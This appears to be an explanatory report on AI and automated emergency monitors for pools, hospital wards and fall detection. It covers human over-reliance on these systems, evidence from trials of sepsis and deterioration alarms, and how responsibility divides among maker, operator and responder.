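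The survey can't show how many emergencies lifeguards would miss because of this reliance. The effect could be trivial if only 17% of them concentrate slightly less, or large if the other 83% have also relaxed without noticing. The respondents volunteered in response to an email from RLSS UK, with a prize draw as an incentive, so they may not be typical of lifeguards. Managers who want to know whether their own pool's staff have relaxed would learn more by testing them than by asking them.

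### Staged emergencies

The obvious test is to stage an emergency without warning and see whether the lifeguard notices. Staged events might also improve detection by making emergencies seem less rare. Airports already add images of fake weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags and tell the screener afterwards that the threat was not real.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students searching for rare letters. They mixed extra images containing a target in with the ordinary ones and gave feedback after each. In one experiment this raised the detection rate for the ordinary targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Many other remedies had failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues had tried, including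 making people respond more slowly and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and in that study they also increased false alarms.

In Becker and colleagues' experiments, when students had to look for both Ts and Os but the staged targets were all Ts, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested this was because they looked first at shapes resembling the usual staged target, rather than searching more of each image. A pool that always sinks the same dummy in the deep end may therefore train its lifeguards to look for motionless bodies there. It should also stage a quiet struggle at the surface, a swimmer floating face down, and a child in trouble in a corner.

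A pool also can't stage nearly enough emergencies to reproduce the experiment, in which between a sixth and a quarter of all images were staged. Evans and colleagues added 50 cancers over nine months, which was too few to make cancer seem common, and the radiologists, who got no feedback, still missed many of them. Staging an emergency every week would probably measure lifeguards' performance but improve it only modestly. WIRH describes one study in which simulated drownings appeared to improve lifeguards' surveillance, but the follow-up lasted only a month.

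The measurement is useful only if the lifeguard doesn't get the monitor's alarm during the test. Otherwise, a good result could mean only that she responds to alarms. A supervisor could receive the alarm instead and pass it on immediately if a real emergency happened during the test.

### Active scanning

Lifeguards in many countries have been taught the 10:20 rule, which requires them to scan their whole zone every 10 seconds and be able to reach any part of it within 20. This routine could stop a lifeguard from relying on the monitor to watch part of the pool, if she could keep it up.

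In *An Investigation of the 10:20 Protection Rule for Detecting Aquatic Hazards*, Smith, Obine and colleagues (2025) found that lifeguards probably can't keep scanning a whole pool every 10 seconds. They showed 25 lifeguards two half-hour films of a pool with about 35 people in it. For one film the lifeguards had to follow the 10-second rule, and for the other they scanned as they liked. When told to follow the rule, they looked at all three thirds of the pool in only 42% of the 10-second periods, and none of them did so in every period. They detected 53% of hazards with the rule and 50% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The hazards included diving in unsafe places and hanging on lane ropes, so these are not detection rates for drowning.

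A monitor can make this harder if it comes with screens to check. In ukactive's survey, 85% of lifeguards who had used a system said nobody had adapted the scanning routine for it. Focus group members pointed out that no one can look at eight screens in ten seconds.

It would be more realistic to give the lifeguard a smaller area, chosen according to the monitor's weaknesses. In the invented example, the monitor missed emergencies only in its blind spots, so each minute she spent watching those was far more useful than a minute spent watching the area it covered. She would still have to watch the rest of the pool, because no real monitor detects every emergency in view and she may notice a struggle before the monitor detects it.

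The wording of the instruction may matter too. Matzen and colleagues told some volunteers to take special care to classify images without a T correctly. These volunteers searched the unmarked images more thoroughly and found more of the Ts that the aid had missed (51% instead of 28% with the least accurate aid). Warning people to look out for the aid's misses had no clear effect. Telling people to check specific areas themselves may therefore work better than reminding them that the system can fail.

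Regular rotation is probably the simplest remedy for a long watch. Sharpe and Smith say their results tentatively support moving lifeguards every 15 to 30 minutes. In ukactive's survey, 93% of lifeguards said regular breaks made the job easier. But half an hour would be too long for the less experienced lifeguards in the animation study, whose performance fell within ten minutes.

Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched each mammogram before seeing the aid's marks, with no increase in false alarms. On a hospital ward, a nurse could similarly record whether she is worried about a patient before opening the sepsis score. This would suit scheduled rounds, but it would not justify delaying an urgent alarm.

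### Showing when the monitor can't see

None of these remedies helps a lifeguard who is relying on a monitor that has stopped working. Suppose the invented monitor is off for 5% of opening hours and she doesn't know. During that time she catches 40% of emergencies, and nobody catches the rest. If a warning light brought her back to full attention, she would catch 70%. That would mean only 1.5 more caught out of every 100 emergencies overall, but a light costs very little.

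According to ukactive, the existing international standard, ISO 20380, requires a pool system to show in at least two ways that its hardware is running. The system must also alert staff immediately if its detection gets worse, and show by how much. Staff can switch off detection in part of the pool, for example during a rescue drill, and the standard has rules for displaying the disabled area and turning detection back on automatically.

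These requirements are sensible, but Patterson and Kunar's experiment suggests that meeting them with an explicit all-clear, such as a green light labelled "pool safe", could make lifeguards rely on the system more. The display should show which parts of the pool the cameras can see, without implying that nobody there is in trouble. A map with the blocked areas shaded would do this and also show lifeguards where to look.

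The warning also has to lead to some action. The team whose system broke for two weeks needed extra lifeguards, so a pool that depends on its monitor should plan to add staff or close part of the water when the monitor fails. If the warning appears every time a swimmer passes in front of a lens, staff will learn to ignore it, as they do with false alarms. Short interruptions could change the shading on the map without making a sound, and only longer ones would trigger a sound.

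Hospital monitors also need to distinguish a low score from no score. The second version of Epic's model cannot reliably score some newly arrived patients who have not had a blood count. A nurse could be reassured by a blank space next to such a patient's name. If the display showed "not enough data to score" instead, she would know that she is the only one watching.

A daughter who used to phone her father every evening may phone only once a week because he has a watch that detects falls. If he falls while the watch is on its charger, he could lie on the floor for days instead of one night. A message that he has not worn the watch since morning would give her a reason to phone that evening.

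## Whether monitors save lives: trials and hospital studies

A monitor saves lives only if it detects emergencies, staff respond sooner because of it, and fewer patients die as a result. A monitor that detects emergencies well can still fail to save lives, because its alarms may come after staff have already acted, or staff may act on them without changing what happens to the patient.

The claim that monitors save lives is the hardest to prove. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital monitor detects 60 of every 100 patients with sepsis. Doctors were already treating 40 of those 60, so only 20 get treatment sooner. If earlier treatment saves one of those 20, mortality falls from, say, 15% to 14%. A trial would need nearly 39,000 septic patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. It would need only about 1,100 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 68% in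 the share of patients who get antibiotics within an hour. Many trials are therefore large enough to show a faster response but far too small to show fewer deaths.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alarms

Arabi and colleagues ran the largest of these trials, SCREEN, in five Saudi hospitals from October 2019 to July 2021. Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 ward admissions. The alarm used a checklist called qSOFA, not machine learning. It sounded when a patient's record showed at least two of three danger signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

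SCREEN was a stepped-wedge trial, in which every ward starts without the alarm and gets it at a randomly assigned time. According to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the software was to run on all 45 wards from the start, with its alarms hidden from staff. Every two months, staff on five more of the wards would begin to see the alarms.

| | Alarms visible | Alarms hidden | Difference after adjustment |
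|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Risk 15% lower |
| Needed drugs to raise blood pressure | 2.9% | 2.8% | Risk 14% lower |
| Emergency call for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds 24% higher |
| Started dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds 20% higher |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds 30% higher |

The crude death rates were almost identical, so the 15% benefit comes entirely from the statistical adjustment. (A critic at Sensible Medicine puts the crude difference at 0.1 percentage points in favour of the alarms, but by the trial's own counts it was very slightly against them.)

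Adjustment is reasonable in a trial like this because most admissions without alarms come early and most with alarms come late, and here a pandemic began in between. On admission, 11.8% of patients in the alarm group had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. In a hypothetical trial, mortality without alarms would rise from 3% in the first half to 4% in the second. Three-quarters of the admissions without alarms would fall in the first half, and three-quarters of those with alarms in the second. An alarm that cut everyone's risk by 15% would then give crude death rates of 3.19% with alarms and 3.25% without, which would look like almost no effect.

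But the result then depends on how accurately the model estimates the number of people who would have died without alarms. Also, only 14.6% of patients in the alarm group set off an alarm, compared with 17.6% of the others, which fits badly with the idea that the alarm group was sicker. Nurses may have recorded observations differently once they could see the alarms, though that is a guess.

The evidence that staff responded is firmer. Among patients who set off an alarm, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours if staff could see it and 6.8% if they couldn't. At some point in their stay, 81% started new antibiotics if staff could see the alarm, compared with 72% if they couldn't. This difference may help explain the extra *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. If the adjusted results are right, the alarms prevented about five deaths per 1,000 patients, while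 about seven more per 1,000 started dialysis. Some of those seven might otherwise have died before they needed it.

Earlier trials were much smaller. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) combined seven of them, with 3,409 septic patients in total. The odds of death were 16% lower with an alarm, close to SCREEN's figure, but the plausible range ran from 40% lower to 18% higher. Patients got antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average in the four trials that measured this. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to recommend screening for sepsis.

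The 2026 edition of the main international sepsis guideline still recommends screening acutely ill, high-risk patients as part of an improvement programme. Guideline Central (2026) lists this among the strong recommendations with the best evidence. The programme also includes standard treatment procedures, so the recommendation doesn't apply to alarms alone. The guideline favours other checklists over qSOFA, which is less sensitive, as NEJM Clinician reports. A hospital that follows this advice won't be using the qSOFA alarm that SCREEN tested. It may catch more patients in time, but will probably have more false alarms too.

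Some trials show only a faster response. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster-randomised trial in a Thai emergency department, where 68% of patients got antibiotics within an hour of triage with a machine-learning alarm and 60% without it. In *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, software identified 1,377 patients at risk of missing the standard three-hour treatment and paged staff about a random half of them. In the paged group, 22.7% of patients received the standard treatment, compared with 17.1% of the others. Mortality was 8.4% in the paged group and 8.3% in the other, but the trial had so few patients that it could easily have missed a real difference of two percentage points in mortality.

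Even when everything works, an alarm that brings sepsis treatment forward by an hour may save few lives. *Refining trial design in sepsis management* (Helms, Póvoa and Jaber, 2024) discusses a large trial in which emergency departments aimed to complete a set of sepsis treatments within one hour. Mortality was no lower than with standard care. An alarm could still save a patient who would otherwise have gone untreated until the next morning.

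More trials are coming, but not all will count deaths. The main outcome of one trial, which began enrolling patients in February 2026, is the time until staff measure a patient's vital signs, according to the registry details on Syfrah.

### Patients whose alarms got a quick answer

The best-known claim that a machine-learning alarm reduces sepsis deaths concerns TREWS, a monitor that Suchi Saria's team developed. Saria also founded Bayesian Health, the company behind it. Scientific American reports that about 2,000 staff used TREWS at five Johns Hopkins sites, in more than 760,000 patient encounters. Staff evaluated almost 90% of its alarms, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, compared with the 6–45% that the researchers say is usual for such systems.

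Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 septic patients for whom the TREWS alarm had sounded before anyone gave antibiotics. Abdelbaky, Elmasry and colleagues (2025) report in *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* that, after adjustment for differences between patients, mortality in this group was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours than when confirmation came later or not at all.

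All of those patients had an alarm, so the study can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Patients did better when staff answered quickly, but they may have done better anyway. Staff can easily confirm an alarm for a feverish patient with an obvious chest infection. An alarm is harder to confirm for a patient with no fever, a failing heart and new confusion, who may also be more likely to die however quickly anyone treats her.

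In this invented example, 10% of patients with clear cases and 20% of those with unclear ones die, and the speed of the response doesn't change any patient's outcome.

| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | 480 | 120 |
| Unclear cases | 160 | 240 |
| Deaths | 80 | 60 |
| Mortality | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The gap is 4.2 percentage points, larger than in the TREWS study. Staffing could produce the same pattern, because a ward with enough nurses will answer alarms sooner and do everything else sooner too.

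Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but medical records contain much less information about how hard they were to diagnose. CIDRAP's *Study casts more doubt on benefits of CMS sepsis bundle* reports on a study of Medicare's sepsis standard in which this difficulty mattered. Patients whose care fell short of the standard were more likely to have no fever, to be confused, and to have a second acute illness. Their mortality was 16.1%, compared with 11.9% for patients whose care met the standard. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for demographics and other illnesses, and it disappeared when they also adjusted for the severity and complexity of each case.

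A comparison like this can also understate the benefit of responding quickly, because staff may respond fastest to patients who look close to death. Without a group that had no alarms, nobody can tell which bias was larger.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* reports a similar comparison with an additional flaw. The researchers divided 2,906 ward patients who set off an alarm into those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours and a "usual care" group of everyone else. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second, or about 15 and 31 patients. But a patient whose heart stops an hour after the alarm, before a doctor has come, is counted in the usual-care group because of the arrest. With so few arrests, a handful of such patients would account for much of the difference.

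### Before and after the alarm

Other hospitals have compared their patients before and after introducing an alarm. COMPOSER is a deep-learning sepsis model that sends alarms to nurses in two San Diego emergency departments. Abdelbaky and colleagues report that in a study of 6,217 patients, sepsis mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower after the alarms began, and the share of patients who got the full standard treatment rose by five percentage points.

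Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If the better treatment explains the fall in deaths, it must have saved almost two of every five extra patients who received it, far more than one would expect. Either the alarms helped in ways that the treatment standard doesn't measure, such as by prompting closer observation, or something else changed over the same period.

A London hospital network introduced a digital sepsis alert in phases, which allows a better comparison than switching it on everywhere at once. In 2020, Honeyford and colleagues reported that with the alert, the odds of death were 24% lower and the odds of timely antibiotics were 71% higher. However, hospitals across England were paying more attention to sepsis in those years, and the phased introduction only partly separates the alert's effect from that trend.

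### Monitors for any kind of decline

Some hospital monitors are designed to detect when patients are getting worse, whatever the cause. Trials of these monitors have produced both the most impressive result and one of the most disappointing.

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that infers how worried nurses are from what they write down. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient tends to take extra measurements and add comments, often before the vital signs change much. The model's result appears as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, which the whole team can see. The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in two American health systems to have the icon or not, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. There were 181 deaths with the icon and 265 without it. NEJM Journal Watch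 gives the rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death prevented for every 250 patients.

That is a very large effect for a coloured icon that nobody had to act on, and there is reason to doubt it because the researchers counted a death only if it was the patient's first bad event. If a patient developed sepsis or went unexpectedly to intensive care, then died a week later, the death did not count. Unexpected transfers to intensive care were 25% more likely with the icon, so some deaths may have been left out because the patient was transferred first. There were about 130 fewer deaths but only about 60 more transfers than the usual-care rate would predict, so the extra transfers can't explain the whole gap. Still, the total number of deaths in each group would be a much better measure.

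The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before any bad event. If a red icon led doctors to discuss such orders sooner, the trial would have excluded some dying patients from the icon group even though the icon had not saved them. The result is encouraging, but another team should repeat the trial and count every death.

In *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026) randomised 10,422 hospital visits on a heart ward in Virginia to beds with or without a display of the patient's changing risk of deterioration. Staff had training but did not have to respond to the display. The two groups did equally well on a combined measure of death, emergency intubation, cardiac arrest and similar events. Clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays,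 and the researchers report that they tended to move sicker patients into them. Staff evidently valued the display, but these moves weakened the trial.

In a third trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), software analysed the electrocardiograms of 15,965 patients in Taiwan and warned the physician when a patient's risk of death was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. This is among the best evidence that an AI alarm can save lives, because the researchers randomised patients and counted deaths from any cause. However, the effect only just reached statistical significance, and the trial tested alerts from single electrocardiograms rather than continuous monitoring.

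#### Alarms that go to a separate team

Several hospital systems no longer rely on ward staff to answer alarms. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme in which nurses at a remote centre reviewed the records of high-risk patients and then contacted the hospital's rapid response team, a mobile group with intensive care skills. The programme started at different times in 19 Californian hospitals. Among patients who crossed the alarm threshold, those at hospitals that already had the programme were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than similar patients at hospitals still waiting for it. The order was not random, but with 19 hospitals, a single local change is unlikely to explain the result.

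In 2026, Nahass and colleagues studied a more direct alert system at 11 New Jersey hospitals. Epic's deterioration index recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes and automatically alerted the response team when a patient reached the top risk category. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the hospitals chose to alert this team instead of the bedside nurse or the patient's main doctor. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* gives the results for 23,132 high-risk patients. Response teams attended 25.3% of hospital stays before the change and 37.5% afterwards, and mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%.

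Part of that fall came from a change in the patients. The odds of death were 24% lower in the crude figures, but 18% lower after adjustment for risk. Even the adjusted figure implies one death prevented for roughly every four extra stays with a team visit, which would be an extraordinarily large effect. The teams may also have reached many other patients earlier. But the hospitals trained their staff and changed their routines at the same time, and Stephen O'Mahony, one of the senior researchers, credits "the partnership around the algorithm". A before-and-after study can't show how much the alarm contributed to the reduction in deaths.

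*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) compared patients who scored just above the alarm threshold with those who scored just below it, at a single hospital using the same index. These patients are very similar, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alarm. Patients just above it were 10.4 percentage points less likely to need a response team, go to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest.

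This measure did not include deaths, and it counted a call to the response team as a bad outcome. In New Jersey, the alarm was supposed to work by prompting more of these calls. Both views can be right, because a team may be called when an alarm catches a problem early or when everyone has missed it until late. A hospital that judges its monitor by the number of team calls has to distinguish between the two.

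### Cardiac arrest on the phone

Blomberg and colleagues (2021) tested an alarm for emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen. Software analyzed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as suspected cardiac arrests. It alerted the dispatcher in a random half of the flagged calls. Of all the flagged calls, 654 were confirmed arrests, or about one in eight, similar to the share of correct alerts from the first Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan.

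The software alone recognised a larger share of all the cardiac arrests than dispatchers did without help. But among the confirmed arrests in the trial, dispatchers recognised 93.1% with an alert and 90.5% without one, a difference that could be due to chance.

One reason is that dispatchers had also recognized most of the arrests that the software could detect, so an alert could help in fewer than one in ten. Dispatchers may also have disbelieved the alerts, since seven in eight were false. The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit. If the true gain is 2.6 percentage points, showing it would take about 3,500 arrests, more than five times as many as the trial had.

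### Why nobody has run a drowning trial

The evidence for pool monitors consists of rescues, such as that of the 77-year-old man in Germany whose heart attack set off an alarm within ten seconds. His rescue shows that the monitor can work, but he might have survived without it if a lifeguard had seen him a few seconds later. No controlled study appears to have compared deaths in pools with and without monitors.

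A rough calculation shows why. The invented pool in earlier sections has one real submersion in five years. If one submersion in 20 ends in death, the pool would average one death per 100 years of opening, or 100 pool-years. The table shows how many pool-years a trial would need for an 80% chance of detecting a benefit if half the pools used a monitor.

| Deaths without a monitor | Monitor prevents half | Monitor prevents a quarter |
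|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 pool-years | 9,400 pool-years | 44,000 pool-years |
| 1 per 1,000 pool-years | 94,000 pool-years | 440,000 pool-years |

Even the easiest case would take five years and almost 1,900 pools, more than seven times the number of British centres known to have the technology. Differences between pools would increase the number of pools needed.

Researchers could not copy SCREEN's design either. Its software ran silently on the control wards, where nurses still checked patients as usual. With the same design in a pool, the software would detect a child on the bottom without alerting anyone. An operator with many pools can't equip them all at once, so a fairer method would be to draw lots for the order of installation and compare the pools that have a monitor with those still waiting.

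Such a trial should measure how long casualties spend under water, which gives much more information per incident than whether they died. Suppose swimmers who need rescuing spend an average of 60 seconds under water, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and the monitor cuts the average to 30. A trial would then need about 126 rescues, which would mean following 126 pools for five years. Ordinary security cameras could record the times in pools without a monitor. People who spend less time under water are more likely to survive, so a clear result would be good indirect evidence that monitors save lives, although it would not show how many.

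### Time on the floor

There is a little more evidence on whether fall monitors improve outcomes, but it is not very encouraging. In England's Whole Systems Demonstrator trial (Steventon et al., 2013), about 2,600 people with social care needs received either their usual care or a set of home sensors and alarms, which could include fall detectors. Over the next year, 46.8% of the people with the equipment went into hospital, compared with 49.2% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial did not measure the effect of fall detectors alone, and its equipment was much cruder than a modern watch.

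Hospital admission is also a poor measure of a fall monitor. A monitor can't prevent the fall, and one that works well may increase admissions because more people are found. Time on the floor is a better measure because a monitor can more directly affect it. Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year. Sixty-six of them fell, and 20 of these lay on the floor for an hour or more at least once. Many had a call alarm, but most of the people who lay there that long hadn't used it, which is the best argument for a monitor that calls for help automatically.

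It would be feasible to test whether automatic monitors shorten the time people spend on the floor after a fall. If a monitor halved the share of fallers who spend at least an hour there, from 30% to 15%, a trial could show it with about 240 people who fall. To include that many, researchers would need to follow about 400 people as old as those in Fleming and Brayne's study for a year. The control group could wear the same watch with only its manual call button working, so nobody would lose help they would normally have. Testing whether shorter waits also reduce deaths would take a far larger trial, but spending ten minutes on the floor instead of all night is a benefit even if it doesn't prevent deaths.

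### Does it matter who gets the alarm?

In hospitals, monitors seem to work best when their alarms go to someone with the time, skill and duty to respond.

| Study | Who saw the alarm | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCREEN | Ward nurses and doctors | Randomised | Fewer deaths, but only after adjustment |
| Keim‐Malpass and colleagues | Ward staff, on a display | Randomised | No benefit |
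| Rossetti and colleagues | The whole care team, as an icon | Randomised | Fewer deaths as a first event |
| *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* | The physician | Randomised | Fewer deaths |
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurses, then a response team | Phased, not randomised | Fewer deaths |
| Nahass and colleagues | A response team | Before and after | Fewer deaths |

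The pattern is less convincing than it looks, because neither study with a separate team was randomised, and non-randomised studies tend to find larger benefits. The icon that Rossetti and colleagues tested also does not fit the pattern, since nobody had to respond to it.

Its success, if real, suggests that it may also matter whether an alarm gives people new information. The icon alerted doctors to worries that nurses had not yet put into words, and the software in Taiwan detected a risk in heart tracings that physicians could easily overlook. SCREEN's alarm, by contrast, repeated signs that a nurse had just written down, and the Danish dispatchers had usually recognised the arrest themselves. This explanation fits the results at least as well as the first one, but there are so few trials that other explanations could easily fit too.

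A hospital system could test the first idea by using the same monitor and threshold everywhere and randomly assigning each hospital to send alarms either to the bedside nurse or to a response team. Every patient would have the monitor, so the trial would avoid the objection to hiding alarms. Until someone runs such a trial, sending alarms to a dedicated team is a sensible choice for a hospital that can staff one, but the evidence doesn't justify promising that it will save lives.

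## How to divide responsibility among maker, operator and responder

A hospital that sends its alarms to a response team has decided who must answer them. But if the monitor misses an emergency, the team gets no alarm. If someone then dies, the maker, the operator and the responder can each blame the other two.

Suppose a maker sends out a software update that stops its pool monitor from detecting bodies in one corner. The pool's duty manager is supposed to test the monitor every morning by sinking a dummy at a random spot, but for the past 30 days he has signed the record without doing the test. A swimmer's heart stops and he sinks in that corner. The lifeguard is at the far end helping a child with cramp, as the pool's procedures require. No alarm sounds, and the swimmer dies.

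### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Who was responsible for this death?" can mean who caused it, whose job it was to prevent it, who deserves blame, or who owes an explanation. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew distinctions of this kind in the 1960s, and they are useful here because the answers to these questions differ.

| Meaning | Who it applies to here |
|---|---|
| Helped cause the death | The maker, through the update |
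| Had the task of preventing it | The lifeguard |
| Deserves blame | The duty manager |
| Owes an explanation | The operator |

The update helped cause the death because an alarm would probably have sounded without it. But if the maker tested the update carefully and the fault came from an unusual feature of this pool, the maker deserves little blame. The lifeguard's job included watching the water, but she was doing another part of her job at the time and couldn't do both.

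The duty manager is the easiest to blame because he signed for tests he hadn't done. Yet the tests might not have saved the swimmer. If the corner is one of 24 equal areas of the pool floor, 30 tests at random spots would have a 28% chance of missing it. The manager deserves about the same blame for skipping the tests whether or not they would have included that corner, since he couldn't have known which areas he would pick.

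The pool's operator owes the victim's family an explanation even if nobody deserves blame, because it ran the pool and holds the records. Someone may also have a duty to reduce the risk of another death. ETtoday's *兒運動中心溺斃！母求償600萬敗訴 法官：盼導入AI爭取時間* (2026) describes a case in Taichung, Taiwan, in which a mother sought compensation for her son's drowning. The courts found the lifeguards were not at fault and rejected her claim, but strongly urged the authorities to look into an AI warning system.

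### The decision-support argument

Governments and pool operators usually describe AI monitors as assistants to lifeguards. CNA's *金門AI泳池監測系統啟用 輔助救生員提升安全* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Kinmen county promised to put people first and technology second when it switched on a pool monitor in June 2026. In *康文署擬推AI防遇溺系統* (2026), from Hong Kong's Information Services Department, an official says a planned system would help lifeguards identify swimmers who may be drowning.

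As guidance for lifeguards, this is sensible. It can also become an argument about blame:

1. The monitor only advises, and the responder decides what to do.
2. The responder had a duty to watch before the monitor arrived, and still has all of it.
3. The responder had the information, the time and the capacity to notice the emergency without an alarm.
4. Anyone who has a duty, is able to carry it out and fails to do so is fully responsible for the result.

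If all four are true, the responder is fully responsible for a death that follows a silent alarm.

The claim that the monitor only advises is more accurate when it raises an alarm than when it stays silent. A doctor who receives a sepsis alarm can examine the patient and decide that the alarm is wrong. When there is no alarm, she has no advice to judge, and the silence may only mean that the model has crashed.

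#### Did the responder have the information?

Sometimes the responder is clearly at fault. *林口運動中心男子溺斃！旁人狂揮手呼救 3個荒唐救生員沒看見* (黃, 2026) reports on a man who fell backwards into a pool in Linkou, Taiwan, and floated face down. Other swimmers signalled to a lifeguard, who didn't notice and walked away. Two more lifeguards realised what had happened only after swimmers had brought the man towards the side and more people were shouting. A court convicted all three of causing death by negligence. The report mentions no monitor, but a monitor's failure to raise an alarm would probably not have excused them.

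A call handler waiting for a signal from an older woman's watch is at the other extreme. If she falls and the watch sends no signal, the handler has no information, so the argument fails completely. A ward nurse is in between. She can see that a patient looks grey and confused, but she can't see a blood result that the laboratory hasn't sent.

#### Was there time?

A lifeguard needs only a few seconds to see a body on the floor of a clear, quiet pool, so the longer she had to watch while a swimmer was under water, the more it counts against her that she missed him. That time can be much shorter than the emergency. If a child is under water for three minutes and she spends two and a half of them treating another child, she had only 30 seconds to watch. Similarly, a nurse with eight patients may be on duty for all six hours in which one of them develops sepsis, but spend only 15 minutes with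 that patient.

#### Were the duty and the capacity undiminished?

Installing a monitor usually leaves lifeguards' formal duty unchanged, according to the pool guidance that ukactive reviewed. But it can make that duty harder to carry out, partly because people watch less closely when a monitor is silent, and partly because operators may change the staffing.

Bangor Aurora's *Poolview FAQs* (2026), a page for swimmers, describes a monitor as support for lifeguards. It also says that the operator considers the cameras' extra visibility when deciding how many lifeguards to use, so a second or third will not always be necessary. As ukactive notes, both UK guidance and the international standard, ISO 20380, allow fewer lifeguards if a risk assessment shows that the pool is just as safe. That permission is hard to reconcile with the standard's statement that these systems "are not designed to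 reduce lifeguard supervision".

Suppose, with invented figures, that two lifeguards catch 70% of emergencies in time and one alone catches 50%. A pool buys a monitor that catches 80% and removes the second lifeguard. If the misses are independent, the remaining lifeguard and the monitor together catch 90%, so most swimmers are safer. But in a corner that the monitor can't see, misses rise from 30 to 50 in every 100 emergencies. The old staffing would have prevented 20 of those 50 misses, though the remaining lifeguard is on duty for all 50. Even if her duty hasn't changed, the operator made it harder to carry out by removing the second lifeguard.

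#### What "fully" does and doesn't show

Even when the responder had the information, time and capacity to act, their fault does not by itself clear the maker or operator, because blaming one party more does not require blaming another less. If a nurse ignores a patient who is plainly very ill, and her manager has disconnected the monitor to save trouble, both may deserve severe blame. Similarly, a maker can prove that the lifeguard was at fault without showing that its own product was adequate.

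### Why responders should still have one clear duty

There is still a strong case for telling lifeguards to watch as if the monitor weren't there. If a manager says that the monitor covers the deep end, the lifeguard may stop watching that end, and a swimmer who drifts into it may have nobody watching him. Making her responsible for the whole zone leaves no such gap. It also gives her a rule she can follow. She couldn't adjust her watching to the software's performance from minute to minute, because she can't tell whether it has just stopped working.

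These arguments support an instruction about how to act, but that instruction does not settle who is to blame afterwards. For example, parents teach children to cross the road as if no driver will stop, but they still blame a driver who runs a red light.

When people overlook this difference, the blame for a failure can fall on the person nearest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person in a "moral crumple zone" takes the blame, which protects the technology. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator light led operators to think that a stuck-open valve had closed. A monitor's silence can mislead a lifeguard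 in much the same way.

The nearest person is easy to blame for practical reasons too. She was there, she can be identified, and her lapse may be on film, while a decision about camera positions may be years old and hard to find in a contract. Dismissing her also costs an operator far less than replacing its cameras.

But Elish's idea is a warning about who tends to get blamed, and it doesn't show that any particular responder is innocent. A lifeguard who spends five minutes on her phone has done something seriously wrong even if the alarm also failed. To decide whether she is in a moral crumple zone, an investigator has to find out what she could have controlled.

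### Responsibility that follows control

A rival principle holds each party responsible for the steps, from sensor to rescue, that it could have changed at reasonable cost.

| Link | Pool | Hospital ward | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable data | Maker (camera positions), operator (lighting, crowding) | Hospital and nurses | Wearer (charging, wearing the watch) |
| Score | Maker | Maker, and the hospital if it retrains the model | Maker |
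| Threshold | Usually the maker | Usually the hospital | Usually the maker |
| Alarm arrives | Maker and operator | Hospital | Maker, phone network |
| Rescue | Lifeguard, and operator through staffing | Nurse or response team, and hospital through staffing | Family, carer or ambulance service |

This principle is valuable because it directs attention to whoever can prevent a repeat. For example, firing a lifeguard won't remove a camera's blind spot. The principle is also fair to the responder, who answers for her own watching and rescue but not for a score she has never seen.

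Assigning responsibility according to control has three weaknesses. The first is that parties could avoid responsibility by giving up control. An operator might ask the maker to lock every setting, while the maker might prefer to leave every setting to the operator. The principle must therefore also cover the decision to give up control. A hospital that buys a model it cannot adjust is responsible for that purchase, and a maker that offers a dangerous setting is responsible for offering it.

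An operator that controls the alarm threshold also needs information to set it well. A hospital may be free to change its threshold but not know how many patients the model misses at each setting. Whoever has that information should have to provide it, and a maker that withholds it should take more of the blame for a poor choice.

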